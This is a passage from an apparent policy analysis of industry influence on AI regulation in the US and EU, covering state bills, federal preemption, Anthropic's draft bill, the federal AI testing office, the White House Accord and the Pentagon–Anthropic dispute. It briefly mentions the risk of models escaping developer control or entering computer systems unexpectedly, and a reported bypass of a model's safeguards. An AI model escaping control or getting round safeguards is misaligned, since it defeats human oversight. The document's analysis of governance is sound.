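Research on AI itself is more recent and mostly descriptive. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* about how industry might capture American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about absent or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how many of them mentioned each of the most common channels of influence.

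| Channel | What it means | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials toward some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research by funding it or employing researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Using prestige to win officials' deference | 7 |
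| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The numbers count how many experts mentioned each channel and don't measure how well it works. The seventeen experts were chosen for their knowledge of AI policy, and they may share assumptions from reading the same articles and attending the same meetings. The interviews are most useful as a list of channels to investigate. Lobbying reports would reveal only part of the second channel and hardly any of the others.

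In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for agenda-setting in public debate by sorting statements from six Senate hearings on AI oversight into themes. The hearings took place in 2023 and 2024 and included about 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success serves the national interest. Leach argues that these ideas made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic.

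Leach says that industry representatives dominated the hearings, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Leach counts ten of them among 16 participants in one place and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in another, so industry's share could be anything from just under half to over 60%.

The larger problem is showing that senators got these ideas from industry. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Leach points out that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. The highest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who had signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful models. The hearings also produced demands for regulation. Altman suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and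 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, later proposed licences for developers of advanced models.

Public comments provide a more systematic record. US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. If an industry controls the result by supplying most of the information, scholars call this information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

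The study began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates and supplementary material. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. Business comments cited less evidence than those from any other kind of organisation, though they should have cited the most if businesses were flooding agencies with technical information. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the rate of business comments.

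Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over information. They also found no reliable difference between businesses and others in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier research had found among food companies. Just 38 organisations of several kinds, including universities and civil society groups, made 55% of the self-citations.

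This evidence has several limits. A count of citations would miss the AI industry's most important advantage, because a frontier company may know unpublished facts about its models and can describe them without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' own rate. Some civil society groups also take company money. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand and colleagues found that after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and in more similar language. Tran and colleagues also couldn't test what the comments achieved, since many of the proposals hadn't led to a rule.

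A review of earlier research suggests that comments sometimes matter. Several studies of other industries found that agencies responded more to businesses than to other commenters. But one study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because they cited comments mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

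### Where the findings agree and where they clash

The findings fit together best if money matters more early in the policy process than late. Donations are hard to connect with votes, and AI super PACs had a poor record in close elections, but donors got more meetings in a randomised experiment. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel. Part of this pattern may come from the methods, though. Researchers can randomise meeting requests but not votes in Congress, so even a large effect on votes would be harder to prove.

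The findings conflict most clearly over information. Nine of the 17 experts thought that companies influence policy by controlling what others learn, while Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less documented evidence than their critics. Both could be right if companies keep their most useful knowledge for private meetings or don't share it at all. In some earlier studies, agencies followed businesses' comments more closely than others'. If they still do, it isn't because businesses cite more evidence. Officials may value the companies' unpublished knowledge, or they may worry about losing investment, as Lindblom argued.

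The studies also disagree about how united the industry is. Public Citizen correctly describes AI lobbying as mostly corporate, but the super PACs spent millions of dollars against each other over how strictly to regulate AI. Baumgartner and colleagues' work suggests that such divisions make money less decisive. The opposing efforts don't cancel out completely, since Anthropic and its competitors may disagree about testing rules and still share an interest in keeping their costs down.

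Researchers can't run the same tests on the early nuclear programme. Congress didn't require reasonably complete lobbying reports until 1995, and super PACs have existed only since 2010. Comparing today's AI lobbying with the surviving records from the 1950s would make AI look more political even if officials had faced the same pressure in both periods.

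## What happened to proposed AI laws

Studies of votes can miss changes that lobbyists win before a vote. The history of a single bill can show some of these changes, because legislatures publish each version of the text and companies often publish the letters they send. If a company asks for a change in July and legislators make it in August, the request probably had some effect. A veto is harder to explain, since a governor can give one reason in public and act on another.

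### California's two attempts

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled and to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

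OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and stopped the attorney general from suing developers before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators replaced the agency with a board inside an existing department, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* recounts, and removed most of the power to sue before harm occurred. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said publicly that he had accepted changes Anthropic proposed.

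Few AI bills show such a clear link between a company's request and a change in the text. But under Carpenter and Moss's test, a change counts as capture only if it also harmed the public interest, and people who wanted a strong law disagreed about whether this one did. Anthropic argued that in such a young field the state should punish bad outcomes rather than prescribe methods. Wiener also needed votes, and the amended bill passed both houses easily.

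Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a system was used for anything risky. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also noted that the state has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, an example of the dependence on investment that Lindblom described.

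The companies got the veto they wanted, but others had wanted it too. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, and some academics feared that it would discourage developers from publishing open models, which anyone can download and alter. One prominent academic critic, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had also founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, so even among academics it is hard to separate financial interests from beliefs. Newsom vetoed about one in six of the bills he received that year, and most of the bills he vetoed had nothing to do with AI.

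Newsom's objection that the first bill covered only the largest models probably didn't decide his veto, because in September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which has the same limit. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't ban dangerous releases, require audits or create special liability for disasters. Newsom could defend these omissions by noting that his veto message had asked for rules based on evidence, and that an expert group he then appointed recommended transparency. Because the experts and much of the industry both preferred disclosure to liability, the outcome can't show which of them persuaded him.

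SB 53 also became weaker before it passed. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects for reporting dangers. The final version mainly covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have less protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

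### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. Technology companies and investors lobbied her for changes, and in November the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores's run for Congress. Hochul at first proposed replacing almost all of the act's text with that of California's law. After negotiations, she signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the new year.

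| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bans release of a model that is too dangerous** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million; $3 million for repeat offences |

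The fines in the amended act are very small for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the $30 million that the original act allowed in about four hours. The amended act's fines can't outweigh the gain from skipping a test, though bad publicity or a later lawsuit might.

The RAISE Act comes closer than SB 1047 to meeting the test for capture. Elected legislators had stated a public aim, companies and investors pushed against it, and Governor Hochul moved the law toward what the companies and investors wanted. But she also had a reason that didn't depend on lobbying, since a company can follow one set of rules more easily than two. She kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and her agreement created a state office to oversee developers. She also signed the act the week after President Trump ordered his officials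 to challenge state AI laws. If she had mainly wanted to please the industry or the White House, she could have vetoed it.

### Europe's AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first text had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that such models weren't "high-risk" in themselves, a label that would have brought strict requirements. TIME obtained the paper in 2023 and reported that the law had moved toward OpenAI's position. The Parliament and national governments still added separate duties for general-purpose models, and kept them even though France, Germany and Italy campaigned for codes of conduct instead. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label, but the final law required much more of frontier AI companies than the Commission's proposal had.

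The law took effect in stages, and companies tried to delay it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to cover the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and those for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, due a year later.

They got only part of what they asked for. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, although the Commission couldn't impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Parliament and national governments both backed those dates in 2026.

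The same companies asked for both delays in the same letter, so lobbying alone can't explain why only one succeeded. The Commission's explanation fits better. The European standards bodies were late writing the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the high-risk rules, while the code of practice for general-purpose models was only just ready. The American government was also pressing Europe to relax its technology rules, and European leaders worried that their economies were falling behind. Both pressures could have made the Commission more willing to accept a delay, but they applied just as much to general-purpose models.

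The delay is weak evidence that frontier AI companies captured the European Union, because most of the postponed rules concern employers, banks and equipment makers, many of them European, and affect frontier AI companies only indirectly.

### The attempt to override state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so state laws matter more. Many companies want federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree.

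Opponents of state regulation also had arguments that didn't depend on profit. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who complained that leading state proposals included audits and even criminal penalties. It also quotes another researcher, Mittelsteadt, who thought 50 different transparency laws could make models harder to understand but strongly favoured a national one. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium because he thought AI would advance much further in ten years and regulators might have no oversight of it.

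On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn withdrew because she wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, and after the deal failed, even Cruz voted for removal. Industry still lost badly, opposed by Republican governors, state attorneys general, child safety groups and musicians, many of whom cared little about frontier models.

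In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that Republicans needed seven Democrats to reach the 60 votes that ordinary bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, but Republicans didn't get that many.

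Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on whether judges agree with the lawsuits and whether states fear losing the money.

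David Sacks, who still held his technology investments under an ethics waiver, helped shape the order. Michigan Public reported that the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, and that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. The order also required officials to consult Sacks in carrying it out and called for him to help draft a preemption law for Congress.

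Of these cases, the order has the strongest evidence for capture. The industry asked for it, an official with a financial interest pushed for it inside the White House, and Congress had recently declined to do the same thing. But Congress's refusal is a weak guide to the public interest, because it isn't a statute in favour of state regulation. Trump and Sacks also argued that conflicting state laws would help China, and both wanted light regulation before the companies began this campaign. Sacks's early failures show that neither he nor the industry could always get what they wanted. Only internal records or testimony could show what changed the president's mind.

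The administration also intervened in particular states. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill on frontier AI in 2026. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in writing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then won a seat in that senate by defeating an incumbent. This suggests that the White House had more power over Utah's legislators than over its voters, though the voters may have had other reasons. Florida's Republican governor has also criticised the administration, according to Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

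### The federal bills of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws. LawAI reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Those abilities helped bring about a compromise that lobbying had failed to produce.

The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, most Democrats thought the preemption was still too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

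In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, and would give smaller developers lighter duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

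Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. By September, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a requirement that developers design against catastrophic risks and a government power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who should run the safety tests. This bill would also override state laws. In 2025, Cruz had led the effort to stop states from regulating AI. A year later he was negotiating federal power over releases, which is hard to explain if lobbyists controlled his position.

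#### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. He said the government should have unsafe models "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have made it difficult to block a model.

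Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill allowed the government to act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. These terms come from Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

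In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act and found two main weaknesses. The first is that the draft let auditors certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft also did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards later, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress.

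The second weakness is that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. For that reason, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

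Hashim also thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research. His publication, Transformer, has a point of view, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds AI safety work. But anyone can check its main criticisms against the published draft.

Profit is one possible reason for the draft's terms, since an AI company earns money from releases and benefits from weak auditors. Hashim suggests another reason, that Anthropic wanted protection from arbitrary orders after the Trump administration had targeted it. A requirement to go to court would provide that protection. If this is right, political hostility toward one company led it to propose weaker controls on all of them. Either motive could explain the blocking rules, but fear of the president doesn't explain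 why the draft would have auditors certify themselves.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked the company to turn its published ideas into legislative language, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company with a reputation for safety now on the defensive. Cimino promised to rewrite the draft's preemption wording.

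Nothing in the draft has become law, so it can't count as capture, but it provides an unusually good way to look for capture later. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. If a later version dropped the standards for auditors or added Anthropic's court test, anyone could compare its wording with the leaked draft. This Congress ends in early January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

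#### Sacks's charge against Amodei

On November 30 Amodei published a plan that went much further than the October draft. It included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. It would also let the government block training as well as releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the many businesses that make small custom models can't.

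Stigler made this argument, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales. The effect depends on who has to comply. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted regulation mainly to keep out small competitors would have fought the exemption of smaller developers from those duties. However, safety advocates do worry about smaller models, especially open ones, so pressure to extend the rules could grow.

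Amodei's plan would cost Anthropic money, because delays and blocked releases would most hurt the companies with the strongest models. It might still help Anthropic by slowing rivals that are close behind. Sacks also has a financial interest, because he invests in the kind of software companies he says the rules would burden. Neither man's interests show whether his argument is correct. The charge of regulatory capture is premature, because Anthropic has asked for rules but the government hasn't adopted them.

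Terry (2026), writing in the conservative National Review, reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, had already called Trump foolish for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. So people who disagree about whether to regulate AI at all are still suspicious of companies that write their own rules.

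In a post on December 7, Amodei answered critics who doubted that Anthropic would support strict laws. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates the post, he admitted that the October preemption terms were too broad and that the company shouldn't have made the document look like a complete bill. He said Anthropic would support all the main parts of his November plan, and that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override the state laws, so its treatment of preemption will be an early test of that promise.

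A bill in Massachusetts would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the bill has divided Anthropic from the other large companies. When companies disagree like this, it is hard to say what "the industry" wants, and therefore hard to show that a law moved toward the industry's position.

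### Famous bills and forgotten ones

People remember SB 1047 and the RAISE Act because powerful groups fought over them in public. American state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and enacted roughly a tenth of them. Many of the enacted laws deal with deepfakes or make companies disclose how they use AI, and large companies often didn't oppose them. Considering only the well-known fights therefore makes industry opposition look more common than it was.

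Studying only famous AI bills can make industry look weaker than it was, because bills that lobbyists stop before a hearing rarely become famous. But most bills on any subject die early, so a researcher can't assume that lobbying stopped a particular one. A fairer study would include every bill on frontier AI, even those that never got a hearing, and check whether the ones that companies opposed failed more often than similar ones they ignored. Some states, including Colorado and Wisconsin, make lobbyists declare whether they support or oppose a bill, which would make such a study easier.

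Lobbying can transform a bill even when the lobbyists have no commercial motive, as happened early in the history of nuclear law. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted and which would have let military officers run the atomic energy programme. Scientists from the Manhattan Project went to Washington to fight it. The following summer, less than a year after Hiroshima, Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. In 1946 no company had atomic energy sales to protect, but Congress had also seen what the bomb could do to a city.

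## How the US government has treated AI companies and its own testing office

Because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, federal oversight depends on what the president and his officials decide. In 2026 they asked most companies for voluntary tests and promises, but they also issued binding orders against one of them, Anthropic. The government office with the most expertise in testing AI models had little influence on these decisions.

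### The federal AI testing office

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements didn't cover every frontier AI company or make the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

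In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed its AI testing office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He also promised that the office would keep AI systems secure. CAISI kept testing whether models could hack computers or help someone build biological or nuclear weapons.

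The office got its third name this autumn, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which NIST's web page describes as industry's main point of contact in government. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to promote an industry while checking its safety, but unlike CAISSI, it could refuse a licence.

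#### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the office. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still joining. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it was hostile toward Anthropic.

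In its statement, the department said Fall would bring the scientific leadership needed to protect national and economic security. It didn't argue that someone who had just left Anthropic shouldn't be testing Anthropic's competitors, though it could have.

Fall left in July. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no reason, although Axios's sources said he had resigned. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, and the office still has no permanent one.

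#### The pause in publishing

In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the office to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to The Wall Street Journal, which linked the instruction to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

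The security argument has some merit, because a detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose one. But the office could have published summaries, or delayed the full reports until developers had fixed the flaws. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute had found in their models.

Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) to let the testing office keep publishing its findings where possible. He agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cyber defence, should help examine dangerous models. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the office had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

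The pause wasn't complete, since NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. If officials were holding back only reports on American models, they may have wanted to protect details that companies had shared in confidence, though this would also spare those companies bad publicity. But OpenAI had called for a stronger testing office days before news of the pause, so at least one large company wasn't asking the government to weaken it.

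#### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to have three of the office's senior officials report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had himself invited the two men to help manage the office.

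The Associated Press reported in November that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the testing office more influence and money. No altered finding has come to light, but an informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell who can overrule the testers.

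### Voluntary review before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under its review process, government specialists develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The head of the NSA uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

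The aim is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does. But some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the testing office was already doing. The order doesn't name the office, and the office's parent agency only advises on the review's design.

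Developers can decline to take part in the review. The order explicitly gives no authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review instead of 30. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangers if large developers stay out, if officials define "covered" models too narrowly, or if the time is too short. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might not qualify for review, because the threshold depends on cyber abilities.

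The order also provided no new money. It binds federal agencies, which had until August 1 to design the scheme, but not companies. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test, the order wouldn't fine the one that skipped testing.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, after a series of alarming AI safety failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for each company to set up four layers of safety checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by independent directors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

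Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the Trump AI accord and circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang then gathered support among the other executives. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but neither company signed it. The original version had no penalties or deadlines.

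On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed that by December 31 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

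The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report. A company that lied to customers or investors about its compliance might break consumer protection or securities law, but the accord sets no penalty for openly breaking the promise.

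A regulated company wrote the first draft of the accord, the government's main response to a safety problem. This is some of the clearest evidence of industry influence on federal AI policy. Carpenter and Moss's test would also require showing that the accord replaced something stricter. Administration officials, who already preferred light regulation, helped shape the text. The accord also leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg's draft will have had a much larger effect than its terms suggest if the accord persuades Congress that a law is unnecessary.

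### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration treated Anthropic very differently. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

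In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 officials ordered its removal within 180 days.

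The Pentagon argues that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. If a company could change its terms or withdraw its product during a conflict, soldiers might lose a tool they depended on. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Calling the company a security risk went further than switching suppliers, because it also kept other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The government also acted inconsistently, since the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

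Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the law. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering a further appeal.

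The $200 million contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the case showed other companies what could happen if they refused the Pentagon. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

This conflict has no close parallel in the nuclear weapons programme. DuPont and General Electric couldn't set conditions on how the military used bombs, because the government owned the plants and everything they produced. Private ownership gave Anthropic the power to refuse a military use. Whether that makes AI harder to govern depends on which was closer to the public interest, the company's limits or the government's demands.

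### The June export control letter

In the second week of June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Around the same time, Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on the company. Axios describes the result as effectively a licensing regime. Anthropic took its Fable and Mythos models offline.

American export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The department had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China this way in 2025, and the letter to Anthropic seems to have worked similarly. A chip maker can keep selling at home while it waits for a licence. But Anthropic sells access over the internet in many countries, and would probably have struggled to cut off every foreign user while serving everyone else.

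The stated concern was security. Amazon had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about safety problems with Anthropic's technology, reportedly including a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon had mixed interests, because it owned part of Anthropic but also sold competing models. Its warning could still have been true, and the testing office was there to check it.

The office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

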